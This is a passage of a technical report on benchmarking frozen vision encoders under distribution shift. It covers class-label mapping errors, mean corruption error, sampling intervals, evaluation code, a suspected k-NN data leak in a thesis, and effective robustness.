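A timm user ran the library's validation script on ImageNet-A and got an accuracy of 0.16% for DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and 0.08% for a ResNet-50 variant. The published accuracy for DeiT-Tiny is 7.213%. The script counted 12 correct answers for DeiT-Tiny instead of 541, and 6 for the ResNet.

The user's command specified a folder and a model but no list of the 200 classes, which almost certainly explains the result. Without a list, the script numbers the class folders from 0 to 199 in alphabetical order and compares those numbers with the head's outputs. The first folder in ImageNet-A holds stingrays, which are output 6 of the head, but the script gives them label 0, the tench. The second holds goldfinches (output 11), which get label 1, the goldfish. Every later label is also at least six too low, so a correct prediction can never match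 its label. The few predictions scored as correct are mistakes that happen to match the wrong label.

The script's `--valid-labels` option takes a file with the 200 output numbers, keeps only those outputs, and renumbers them from 0 to 199. This corrects the mapping and restricts the answers. Setting the other 800 outputs to minus infinity would not have corrected the mapping, because the remaining outputs would have kept their old numbers.

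An accuracy near 0.1%, the rate for random guessing among 1,000 classes, is a reason to check the label mapping before blaming the encoder. A mapping error is harder to notice on ImageNet-A because some networks normally score very low there. A quick test is to run clean photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 classes through the same code. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on these photographs.

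### One ObjectNet label, several outputs

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports 18,574 images in the 113 shared classes, with between 55 and 284 per class. Accuracy over all images therefore gives the largest class about five times the weight of the smallest. Averaging the per-class accuracies weights the classes equally and can give a different score.

ObjectNet's classes can also be broader than ImageNet's. It has one class for bicycles, while ImageNet has separate classes for mountain bikes and tandems. Suppose the head gives an overturned bicycle a probability of 0.30 for mountain bike, 0.20 for tandem and 0.35 for umbrella. If the code takes the highest single output, the prediction is "umbrella". If it first adds up the outputs that belong to each ObjectNet class, the prediction is "bicycle", with 0.50. Either rule is defensible, but an ObjectNet score is hard to reproduce unless the paper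 reporting it also gives the mapping and the rule.

### Images with several correct answers

ReaL accepts any of an image's valid labels, so "desk" can be a correct answer for a photograph originally labelled "monitor". With pᵢ for the top prediction and Lᵢ for the set of labels of image i,

ReaL accuracy = (number of images with pᵢ in Lᵢ) / (number of images with at least one label).

*Are we done with ImageNet?* lists 57,553 labels for 46,837 of the 50,000 validation images. The other 3,163 images have no label and are excluded from the accuracy calculation. Code that divides by 50,000 instead of 46,837 would report an accuracy of 90% as 84.3%.

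This scoring removes an advantage that the original labels give some classifiers. Photographs of desktop computers nearly always also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a classifier that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original "desktop computer" label only 29.9% of the time. Two of the best networks of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time, apparently because they had learned which of the valid labels ImageNet usually uses.

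Some classes also overlap in meaning. Volkov and colleagues extend each label set with equivalent classes, so "notebook computer" always counts as correct for a laptop. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) also accepts a class broader than the label. It allows "tusker" (any animal with tusks) for an African elephant, but not "African elephant" for a tusker, which might be a boar.

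More permissive rules give higher scores, so results under different rules shouldn't share a table column. ImageNet-C could use ReaL's labels because its images are made from the same photographs that ReaL relabeled. Computing its usual error score would then require remeasuring AlexNet's errors, because the published ones are based on the original labels.

The shifted sets have wrong labels of their own. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues looked at images for which GPT-5.4 (a language model that accepts pictures) and a large SigLIP 2 model predict the same class. On ImageNet-A, this shared prediction contradicts the label 14.80% of the time. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, with corrected labels, it does so only 2.57% of the time. They attribute the excess to wrong labels in the test set:

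| Test set | Disagreement on ImageNet (%) | Disagreement on the test set (%) | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.74 | 11.15 | 436 (4.4% of the set) |
| ImageNet-A | 2.57 | 14.80 | 433 (5.8%) |
| ImageNet-R | 2.97 | 4.99 | 456 (1.5%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.74 | 13.38 | 2,861 (5.6%) |
| ObjectNet | 5.30 | 8.96 | 436 (2.3%) |

They call these numbers lower bounds because images on which the two models disagree could also be mislabeled. But the bound holds only if both models make the same mistake no more often on the shifted images than on ordinary ones. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because networks misclassify them.

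### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates per encoder, for 15 corruptions at five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich combine them into the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption c, add up the encoder's errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + … + A(c,5)].

Here E(c,s) is the encoder's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(c,s) is AlexNet's. The mCE is the average of the 15 values of CE(c), usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and a worse network can score above 100.

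The division is there because some corruptions hide the object more than others. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on changes in brightness and 88.6% on Gaussian noise. Take an encoder with identical errors on both:

| | Brightness | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's errors at severities 1 to 5 (%) | 20, 22, 25, 29, 34 | 20, 22, 25, 29, 34 |
| Their sum | 130 | 130 |
| AlexNet's sum | 282.5 | 443.0 |
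| Corruption error | 46.0 | 29.3 |

The same mistakes count 57% more under brightness. One extra point of average error on brightness adds 0.12 to the mCE, compared with 0.07 on impulse noise, where AlexNet's error is 92.3%.

This weighting can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, on these two corruptions alone, encoder A has average errors of 20% on brightness and 40% on noise, while encoder B has 30% and 29%. B has the lower mean error, 29.5% against 30%. But A's corruption errors average 40.3 and B's 42.9, so A has the better normalised score. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline could replace AlexNet. With a baseline that is always wrong, the mCE would equal the plain mean error.

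*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the mean error and the mCE, which is good practice because the two are easy to confuse. When a table doesn't name its metric, a familiar network can help to identify it. These are the figures for the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, where the mean error and accuracy follow from its rounded corruption errors:

| Metric | ResNet-50 |
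|---|---|
| mCE | 76.7 |
| mean error | about 61% |
| mean accuracy | about 39% |
| relative mCE | 105.0 |

*Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, ecosyste.ms' copy of the ImageNet-C code page, has a leaderboard that lists mCE next to clean error. According to the page, one of the listed papers started from a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6, so its improvement is larger than the table suggests. The two versions of the baseline differ by four points, which is a good reason to compute all the scores in a comparison with one pipeline and one set of AlexNet errors.

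### Relative mCE

An encoder can have a low mCE simply because it makes few mistakes on any image. The relative mCE tries to isolate the damage from the corruption by subtracting the clean error from every term:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(c,s) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [A(c,s) − A(clean)].

The ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% on clean images to an average of about 70.9% on Gaussian noise, an increase of 47.0 points. AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45.1 points. The ResNet-50's relative corruption error on Gaussian noise is therefore 47.0/45.1, or 104%. Its average over all corruptions is 105.0%, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, even though the mCE had fallen by 23 points.

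That conclusion relies on the relative mCE, which can give a poor classifier a perfect robustness score. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image has the same error with and without corruption, so its relative mCE is zero. More generally, a network with a high clean error has less accuracy to lose. The relative mCE also divides by AlexNet's loss of accuracy, which can be small. AlexNet loses only 17.2 points on JPEG compression, and SqueezeNet, a small network with slightly better clean accuracy than AlexNet, has a relative error of 229 there. The relative mCE makes sense mainly for comparing encoders with similar clean accuracy. Effective robustness can handle encoders with different clean accuracy because it compares each one's accuracy with what other models' results would predict.

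### Sampling error

A test set is a finite sample, and a different sample of similar images would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 80% accuracy on ImageNet-A's 7,500 images, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is ±0.9 points. At the same accuracy, the interval is ±0.8 points on ImageNet-V2, ±0.6 on ObjectNet, ±0.5 on ImageNet-R and ±0.35 on ImageNet-Sketch.

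ImageNet-C's 3.75 million files come from only 50,000 photographs, with 75 versions of each. An encoder that fails on a photograph in light fog will probably fail on it in thick fog too, so treating the files as independent gives a confidence interval that is far too narrow, at ±0.04 points. Resampling whole photographs, with all their versions kept together, accounts for this dependence.

The formula is also inaccurate near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues used Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution and avoid this problem. For the 12 correct answers in the timm case, such an interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.28%, which includes the 0.1% accuracy expected from random guessing.

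### Two encoders on the same images

Suppose encoder A gets 6,000 ImageNet-A images right (80%) and encoder B gets 5,925 (79%). Their separate intervals overlap, and many readers would call this a tie. But both encoders saw the same images, and those that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements matter. If A alone is right on a images and B alone on b images, the difference in accuracy is (a − b)/n, with a standard error of

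√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n.

If a = 340 and b = 265, the lead of one point has an interval of ±0.64, so it is probably real. If a = 1,050 and b = 975, the accuracies are the same but the interval is ±1.18, so the lead could be due to chance. Telling these cases apart requires the predictions for each image, which a results table doesn't contain but which take almost no effort to publish as a file.

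Neither interval covers the variation between probe runs. Fitting a linear probe usually involves random starting weights, image order and often crops, so a second run gives a slightly different head. Suppose five runs for A score 79.7, 79.8, 80.0, 80.1 and 80.4% on the shifted set, a standard deviation of 0.27 points. If B's heads vary as much and each encoder has only one run, the interval for A's lead grows from ±0.64 to about ±1.0, as large as the lead. Averaging the scores of five runs per encoder narrows it to about ±0.7. An evaluation should measure this variation on the shifted sets as well as on clean images. A k-NN head with a fixed bank does not vary between runs.

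### What an average hides

Volkov and colleagues found that DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 have nearly the same accuracy on validation photographs with a single valid label, at 88.97% and 89.11%. But on the 284 images where recognising the object requires reading text, SigLIP 2 leads by 96.5% to 90.1%. It also leads by 84.9% to 81.7% on 410 drawings, toys and other renditions, although with so few images that gap could be chance. Someone who wants to sort product packaging would choose SigLIP 2 for its lead on images with text, which the overall scores don't show.

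The mCE hides differences in the same way. The ResNet-50's corruption errors range from 57 on brightness to 89 on glass blur. Within a single corruption such as fog, an encoder with a 20% error at every severity gets the same score as one with 10% at the first four severities and 60% at the last, though the second is a poor choice if heavy fog is expected.

An average over several test sets can include mean accuracy on ImageNet-C but not mCE directly, because lower mCE is better and 100 means "as bad as AlexNet". Pooling all the images would let ImageNet-C's 3.75 million files dominate the average, so the usual choice is to give each set equal weight. Even then, the sets on which encoders differ most largely determine the ranking. If encoders span 40 points on ImageNet-A and 4 on ImageNet-V2, the average mostly ranks them by ImageNet-A. A table with one column per test set avoids these problems,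 and if it includes an average, the caption should list the sets and their weights.

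## Running shared evaluation code and checking the result

Several groups have published code for testing on shifted images, but each covers a different part of the procedure. Many of the packages test complete classifiers rather than frozen encoders with a new head.

### What the public code covers

VISSL, a Facebook library for self-supervised encoders, was built for this kind of test. Its *Benchmark* covers ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ReaL, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, but not ImageNet-C. Given a file of encoder weights, the code either fits a linear probe on ImageNet or fine-tunes the whole network, then scores the result on the test set. Only the linear probe tests a frozen encoder. The two commands differ only in whether a long configuration name ends in `linear` or `fulltune`, so it is easy to run the wrong one. The documented commands also handle one test set at a time,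 so scores on two sets may come from separately fitted heads.

Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 repositories contain the scripts closest to the procedure in this report. Both can fit linear probes and run k-NN on frozen features. Google's robustness_metrics and the ImageNet testbed of Taori and colleagues need a model that already outputs class scores, so the user has to fit the head elsewhere and attach it. timm publishes a table of scores for complete classifiers, which is useful mainly for checking one's own pipeline on a known network. LAION's CLIP Benchmark builds classifiers from text prompts. It can also fit linear probes, but it trains them on each dataset's own training images, which doesn't test an ImageNet head on shifted images.

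| Code | Image transform | Head | Class mapping | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISSL | in the configuration file | linear probe or full fine-tuning | in the configuration file | in the configuration file |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 scripts | a default (224 pixels in DINOv2) | linear probe or k-NN | left to the user | several kinds of accuracy |
| robustness_metrics | left to the user | left to the user | built in | accuracy, calibration and others |
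| ImageNet testbed | set for each model | left to the user | built in | accuracy |
| timm's results | each network's own | the network's own | built in | accuracy |
| CLIP Benchmark | each encoder's own | text prompts, or a probe for each dataset | class names | accuracy, overall and per class |

Most of this code dates from 2020 to 2023, and newer versions of PyTorch or TensorFlow can break it. timm is the safest choice because its developer kept releasing new versions through 2025. VISSL's benchmark page gives no maintenance status. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C repository had not changed since August 2022, according to a catalogue record copied in March 2025. For the other packages, the date of the latest commit and the number of unanswered bug reports are a quick guide to whether anyone would still fix a bug in 2026. Old code can still give correct results when run with the library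 versions it was written for.

### One run with several test sets

The DINOv2 script `linear.py` can fit a probe once and score it on any number of test sets. Suppose a user wants scores on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. With shortened names, the important options are:

```
--train-dataset               ImageNet-train
--val-dataset                 ImageNet-val
--test-datasets               ImageNet-V2   ImageNet-R
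--test-class-mapping-fpaths   None          imagenet_r.npy
```

The run then goes as follows:

1. The script fits 52 linear probes side by side on random crops of the training photographs. They combine 13 learning rates with four kinds of input: the CLS tokens of the last block or of the last four, each with or without the averaged patch tokens.
2. It scores every probe on the validation photographs and keeps the most accurate one.
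3. It runs the ImageNet-V2 pictures through the encoder and this probe. The entry `None` means that all 1,000 outputs stay in their usual order.
4. For ImageNet-R, it loads a file with 200 output numbers. The list begins 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, for goldfish, great white shark, hammerhead, stingray and hen. The script picks these columns from the same probe's 1,000 scores, so goldfish moves from position 1 to position 0, which is its label in ImageNet-R.

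Picking columns has the same effect as timm's `--valid-labels` option. The script pairs mapping files with test sets by position, so their order must match.

The released DINOv2 code has loaders only for ImageNet-1k and the larger ImageNet-22k, so the user has to write a short loader for each shifted set. Selecting output columns also can't represent ObjectNet's broader labels, so the user has to add a few lines that combine the outputs belonging to each label.

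### Cached features and stored corruptions

Running the encoder accounts for nearly all of the computation. Siméoni and colleagues report that their largest DINOv3 encoder uses 14,515 billion operations to process one 512 × 512 image. Applying a linear probe to the resulting features takes about 8 million operations, less than a millionth as many. If the features are cached on disk, the encoder needs to process each image only once.

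On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, one pass over the 1.28 million training photographs takes about 13 hours. Ten epochs with fresh random crops take more than five days, while centre crops need only one pass because its outputs can be cached and reused. Storing 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes 8 kilobytes per image, or 10.5 gigabytes for the whole training set. An attention-based head needs all 1,024 patch tokens from each image, and storing those would take almost 11 terabytes.

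Caching the test features can save even more time. ImageNet-C has 3.75 million files, so one pass takes about 38 hours on the same GPU. Once the features are stored, which takes 31 gigabytes, testing a new head takes minutes. The main danger is a stale cache. If someone changes the crop or the encoder weights but reuses the old files, the code runs normally and scores the wrong features. Putting the weights, transform and library versions in the name of the cache folder helps prevent this.

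For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer their stored JPEG files to corruptions computed in memory, because they make evaluation deterministic and consistent. Many of the corruption programs use random numbers. The frost program, for example, overlays a random crop of a frost photograph. If a user generates the corruptions on the fly, the classifier can barely get an image right in one run and misclassify it in the next. Different versions of the image libraries can also change the pixels.

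Stored image files expose every encoder to exactly the same noise, so their individual mistakes can be validly compared. However, the files are JPEG-compressed and cropped to 224 pixels, so it may be worth generating new ones for an encoder that runs at 512 pixels. In that case, it is best to generate them once, save them without compression and use them for every encoder.

### An ImageNet-C score above clean accuracy

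Code that runs without errors can still produce wrong scores, and comparing them with other results often reveals this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Bamberg, is a good case for practicing this comparison. It tests 28 combinations of encoder and k-NN settings on many of the usual test sets and on new images rendered in a game engine.

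The highest k-NN accuracy on clean ImageNet in the thesis is 87.5%, from a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet. The highest on ImageNet-C is 96.2%, from DINOv3 ViT-L, which scores only 83.3% on clean ImageNet. For both DINOv3 figures to be correct, corrupting the images would have to raise the encoder's accuracy by about 13 points.

The figure is also inconsistent with the DINOv3 paper, which reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for the largest encoder with a linear probe. That is an accuracy of about 80% if 19.6 is a plain error rate, or about 85% if it is an mCE.

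A k-NN bank that contains the clean validation photographs would produce such a result, because the classifier can match each corrupted image to its clean original and copy the label. Suppose k = 20 and τ = 0.07, and the nearest neighbors of a foggy goldfish photograph are its clean original, with a similarity of 0.95, and 19 lobster photographs, each with a similarity of 0.70. The original's vote counts exp(0.25/0.07) ≈ 36 times as much as each lobster's, so it outweighs all 19 combined.

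This would also fit the change in which encoder leads. DINOv3 is very good at matching pictures of the same thing. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3-L scores 63.1 on a test of finding other photographs of the same Oxford landmark, while a SigLIP 2 encoder of the same size scores 21.4.

The thesis describes Leinberger's bank as fixed to ImageNet-1K features but doesn't specify whether they came from the training or validation split. One sign that they came from the validation split is that the code removes each image from its own list of neighbours when the test images are ImageNet-1K itself. Clean accuracy is measured on validation photographs, so this step is necessary only if the bank contains them. But it could also be a precaution that never had any effect.

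The scores on ImageNet-Hard also suggest a leak. Taesiri and colleagues filled this set with pictures that networks got wrong even after hundreds of attempts at zooming, yet the 28 combinations average 45.6% on it, compared with 41.5% on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Some of the pictures are corrupted ImageNet photographs, which a leak would make easy. Newer encoders could also simply be better at such pictures, though even the weakest combination reaches 19.5%.

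The results on ImageNet-Mini, a small subset of ImageNet, are evidence against a simple leak. According to the thesis, the code excluded a picture from its own neighbours only on ImageNet-1K. If ImageNet-Mini's pictures were in the bank, each would be its own nearest neighbour, with a similarity of 1, and accuracy should be close to 100%. The best score is 88.9%. A bank of validation photographs and a Mini set drawn from training photographs would explain both results, but the thesis doesn't specify this split either. One combination scores only 5.4% on ImageNet-Mini, while none falls below 67% on full ImageNet, so the Mini scores may have a separate fault.

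The most likely explanation is a leak, with the bank containing the original photographs from which the corrupted pictures were made. ImageNet-C's files keep the names of those photographs, so anyone with the code could quickly check for a leak by listing the nearest neighbours of a hundred corrupted pictures and looking for their originals. Building the bank from training photographs only would prevent the leak.

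### An ObjectNet score below half the published one

Leinberger lists a comparison with published accuracies as one check on the pipeline. For DINOv3-L on ObjectNet, this comparison shows a large gap. The thesis reports 35.1% and the DINOv3 paper 74.8%. The two evaluations differ in several ways that could lower the thesis's score:

- k-NN instead of a linear probe
- 256 × 256 pixels instead of 512 × 512
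- a choice among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the paper may have allowed only the shared ones
- possibly a mapping that accepts only one ImageNet class for each ObjectNet label
- possibly different cropping, or an untrimmed red border
- possibly a small bank, with 50 photographs per class if it holds only the validation set.

The results for other encoders help to narrow this down:

| Encoder | ImageNet-R, thesis (%) | ImageNet-R, paper (%) | ObjectNet, thesis (%) | ObjectNet, paper (%) |
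|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 50.5 | 68.4 | 27.2 | 57.3 |
| DINOv2-L | 61.8 | 79.1 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| DINOv3-B | 36.9 | 76.7 | 10.9 | 64.1 |
| DINOv3-L | 71.7 | 88.1 | 35.1 | 74.8 |

Resolution is probably a minor factor. Siméoni and colleagues tested the convolutional versions of DINOv3 at both 256 and 512 pixels, and the larger size added 5 to 6 points on ObjectNet. In the thesis, DINOv2-L received 518-pixel images, more than the 448 pixels in the paper, and it still scored 33 points lower. (This relies on the image sizes in the thesis's list of models. Another passage describes the usual crop to 224 pixels without naming exceptions.)

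Another possible mistake, scoring all 50,000 ObjectNet pictures when only 18,574 belong to classes shared with ImageNet, is unlikely to explain DINOv3-L's 35.1%. A perfect classifier scored this way would reach only 37.1%, so DINOv3-L would have had to get 94% of the usable pictures right, far more than with the paper's linear probe.

ImageNet-R is a rough control because it uses the same head and the same choice among 1,000 classes as ObjectNet. Excluding DINOv3-B, the thesis's scores are 16 to 18 points below the paper's on ImageNet-R and 30 to 40 points below on ObjectNet. The difference suggests a cause that affects ObjectNet in particular. The first thing to check is the label mapping, followed by the cropping of ObjectNet's long phone pictures. It is also possible that k-NN performs worse on unusual viewpoints than on drawings, but testing this would require running both heads on the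 same features.

DINOv3-B seems to have a separate problem. The thesis reports 79.2% clean accuracy for it and 53.8% on ImageNet-V2, but the line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts about 67.7% on ImageNet-V2 at that clean accuracy. The other three encoders in the table are within two points of the line.

This encoder's collapse is more likely due to a fault in the evaluation, such as different weights or a different transform for some of the test sets, than to the encoder itself. Leinberger discusses its collapse on rendered plastic objects and suggests that mid-sized encoders may learn to rely too much on texture, or that this one's training was unstable. But ImageNet-V2 contains ordinary photographs with ordinary textures, and the DINOv3 paper shows no collapse for this encoder on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

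Identical rows are another warning sign. In the thesis's main tables, the k-NN results for the transformer Swin-L with and without fine-tuning on ImageNet are the same in every column. The results for the two versions do differ for the smaller Swin encoders, so the code may have loaded the same Swin-L weights twice.

### What to report

Many of these questions would have an immediate answer if the thesis gave a few more details. A published mapping also needs to be the one that the code reads. The table in the thesis's appendix gives sofas the output number 0, which belongs to the tench, but sofas reach an average accuracy of 60.8%, so the code must have used another number. For others to reproduce a result, a report should state:

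- the exact encoder weights, and the layer and tokens that supply the features
- the image size, resizing method, crop and library versions
- the type of head, the images it was fitted on, all the settings tried and the rule for choosing among them
- for k-NN, the values of k and τ, the split in the bank and any images removed from it
- the version of each test set, the number of images scored, and whether corruptions came from stored files
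- the mapping file, the permitted answers and the rule for labels that cover several classes
- the formula for each score, including the AlexNet errors behind an mCE
- the number of runs, the random seeds and the version of the evaluation code.

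## Comparing encoders by their scores

The main robustness table in the DINOv3 paper (August 2025) is a good starting point for comparing frozen encoders, because Siméoni and colleagues fitted the heads for nine encoders themselves under one protocol. The table shows which encoder scores higher on each test set, but a higher score may not mean more robustness, since encoders that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on shifted ones too.

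### Nine encoders under one protocol

Every encoder divided each image into 1,024 patch tokens. The last column gives mCE (lower is better) on ImageNet-C, and all other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Learned from | Clean | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | captions | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
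| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| AIMv2 | captions | 87.9 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 29.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | captions | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 33.0 |
| AM-RADIO | other encoders | 88.0 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 | 27.1 |
| Web-DINO | images alone | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| Franca | images alone | 84.8 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
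| DINOv2 | images alone | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |

These encoders now differ little in clean accuracy. Their scores span 4.5 points on the ordinary validation images and only 1.9 on ReaL, but 25.7 on ObjectNet and 32.5 on ImageNet-A. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by only 1.1 points on clean photographs, but by 10.0 on ImageNet-R and 12.6 on ObjectNet.

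DINOv3's scores are closer to those of the two best caption-trained encoders, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2. Perception Encoder, another Meta model, beats DINOv3 in every accuracy column by 0.2 to 2.1 points, but DINOv3 has the lower corruption error. Siméoni and colleagues write that DINOv3 exceeds SigLIP 2 on both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Its 2.3-point lead on ImageNet-A is clear, but its 0.4-point lead on ObjectNet is within sampling error.

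SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 in all six accuracy columns, but its mCE on ImageNet-C is 5.9 points worse. Anyone who left out ImageNet-C, perhaps because it contains 3.75 million files, would miss the only test in the table that DINOv2, the older encoder, wins.

The table compares encoders at equal numbers of patch tokens but not at equal network sizes, which matters for claims that one family of encoders beats another. In a second table, Siméoni and colleagues compare smaller versions, reporting ReaL accuracy instead of ordinary clean accuracy. At the ViT-B size (about 86 million weights for DINOv3), SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 both reach 89.3% on ReaL, but SigLIP 2 leads by 3.9 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ObjectNet. At the ViT-L size, those leads shrink to 1.1 and 0.2 points. A DINOv3 encoder with 840 million weights scores 90.0% on ImageNet-R and 78.6% on ObjectNet. The flagship has 5.9 billion more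 weights and scores about one point higher on ImageNet-R and half a point higher on ObjectNet.

### Results from other protocols

The original table also has three rows for supervised vision transformers that Google trained on JFT, its private collection of 3 to 4 billion labelled images. The largest, ViT-22B, has 22 billion weights and scores 89.5% on clean images, 94.3% on ImageNet-R, 83.8% on ImageNet-A and 74.3% on ObjectNet. Siméoni and colleagues mark these published results as not directly comparable with their own.

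They then compare the scores anyway, and conclude that SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder now beat the strongest supervised models on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. SigLIP 2's lead on ImageNet-A is only 0.8 points, and changes in resolution and framing can move a score on that test set by ten times as much, so the lead is not evidence that SigLIP 2 is better. Perception Encoder's leads of 5.2 and 5.9 points are better evidence, but only running ViT-22B through the same code would show whether either model beats it.

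The same caution applies to newer results. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder*, from February 2026, also fits linear probes for ten epochs, but it resizes test images to 256 pixels, crops them to 224 and tries five base learning rates. DINOv3's protocol uses larger images and tries more settings. Putting the newer encoder's clean accuracy in a column of results from DINOv3's protocol could make it look worse for reasons unrelated to its features.

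*CanViT* (2026) is closer to the DINOv3 protocol. Meta released a trained ImageNet head only for its largest DINOv3 encoder and published no ordinary clean accuracy for the smaller transformers. *CanViT* supplies heads for five of these at 512 × 512 pixels, and all five match or exceed the ReaL accuracies in the DINOv3 paper. The smaller encoders' shifted scores can then be compared with a clean accuracy, though the two numbers would come from different heads. It would be better to run the new heads on the shifted sets as well.

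### AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP

Apple's AIMv2, which has 3 billion weights, and EVA-CLIP, an open CLIP-style encoder with 18 billion, both classify 87.9% of ordinary images correctly. Better accuracy on ordinary images therefore can't explain why either encoder scores higher than the other on shifted ones.

| Test set | AIMv2 | EVA-CLIP | Better encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 79.5% | 79.3% | tie |
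| ReaL | 89.7% | 89.5% | tie |
| ImageNet-R | 82.3% | 85.2% | EVA-CLIP by 2.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 67.1% | 64.0% | AIMv2 by 3.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 74.5% | 81.6% | EVA-CLIP by 7.1 |
| ObjectNet | 69.0% | 71.9% | EVA-CLIP by 2.9 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 29.5 | 33.0 | AIMv2 by 3.5 |

Sampling error could explain the gaps on V2 and ReaL, but the other gaps are too large for that. The variation between probe runs is unknown, but it would have to be unusually large to explain them. Neither encoder is more robust to every kind of shift. AIMv2 is a reasonable first choice for classifying scanned pencil drawings or noisy camera frames, and EVA-CLIP for household objects photographed from odd angles.

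The opposite results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are surprising, since both consist of depictions and they probably share some images. EVA-CLIP may do better on colourful renditions such as paintings and toys, and AIMv2 on bare outlines. Alternatively, the 200 classes of ImageNet-R could favour EVA-CLIP. Scoring both encoders on only those 200 classes of ImageNet-Sketch would tell the two explanations apart.

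An average score hides these differences. EVA-CLIP leads by 2.5 points on average over ImageNet-R, Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but by only 0.9 without ImageNet-A. Most of its apparent advantage in robustness therefore comes from a test set made of images that one old network misclassified.

### Effective robustness

Encoders usually differ in clean accuracy, so comparing their shifted scores mixes clean accuracy with robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on clean images to 75% on shifted ones, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets but loses 14 points, while the first loses 5. Comparing the drops doesn't solve the problem, because even ordinary models lose different amounts at different levels of clean accuracy.

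Their measure, effective robustness, compares a model with what ordinary models of the same clean accuracy achieve. It needs a set of baseline models, for which they used 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method. A curve β through the baseline models predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, and the effective robustness of a model f is what remains:

ρ(f) = accuracy on the shifted set − β(clean accuracy).

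The curve becomes a straight line on the logit scale, where an accuracy x turns into

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The scale stretches both ends, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. This makes sense because the first change halves the errors. With slope w and intercept b, the prediction is

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where expit(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns a logit back into an accuracy.

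Take an invented line with slope 1 and intercept −0.6, and a model with 80% clean accuracy:

1. Its clean logit is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386.
2. The line predicts a shifted logit of 1.386 − 0.6 = 0.786.
3. Turned back into an accuracy, this is 1/(1 + exp(−0.786)) = 68.7%.
4. If the model actually scores 75% on the shifted set, its effective robustness is 75 − 68.7 = 6.3 points.

Suppose a second model has 90% clean accuracy and 80% shifted accuracy. The line predicts 83.2% shifted accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is −3.2 points, although it is more accurate than the first model on both sets. A user choosing between the two for these images should take the second. Effective robustness helps identify training methods that do more than raise accuracy in general, but it does not replace accuracy as a measure.

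A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted images than an ordinary model, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy from applying a robustness method to an existing model. On a test of small changes between video frames, networks trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50s trained this way had a relative robustness of −8.5 points, so they made more mistakes on the shifted frames than ordinary ResNet-50s.

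Sometimes no baseline line is necessary. Siméoni and colleagues compare two ConvNeXt-L networks, a convolutional design, at 256 pixels. One learned from the labels of ImageNet-22k, and the other learned to imitate the large DINOv3 encoder. The supervised one leads by 0.7 points on ReaL, but the DINOv3 one leads by 22.9 on ImageNet-R, with 81.3% against 58.4%. Any rising line would predict slightly less for the network with the lower clean score, so the DINOv3 version has more effective robustness whatever the line's slope. The same reasoning covers AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP. At equal clean accuracy, the prediction cancels out, and the gap in shifted accuracy is the gap in effective robustness. (This holds exactly only if the two also have equal clean accuracy on the classes in the shifted set, which the table doesn't give.)

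### How well the line holds

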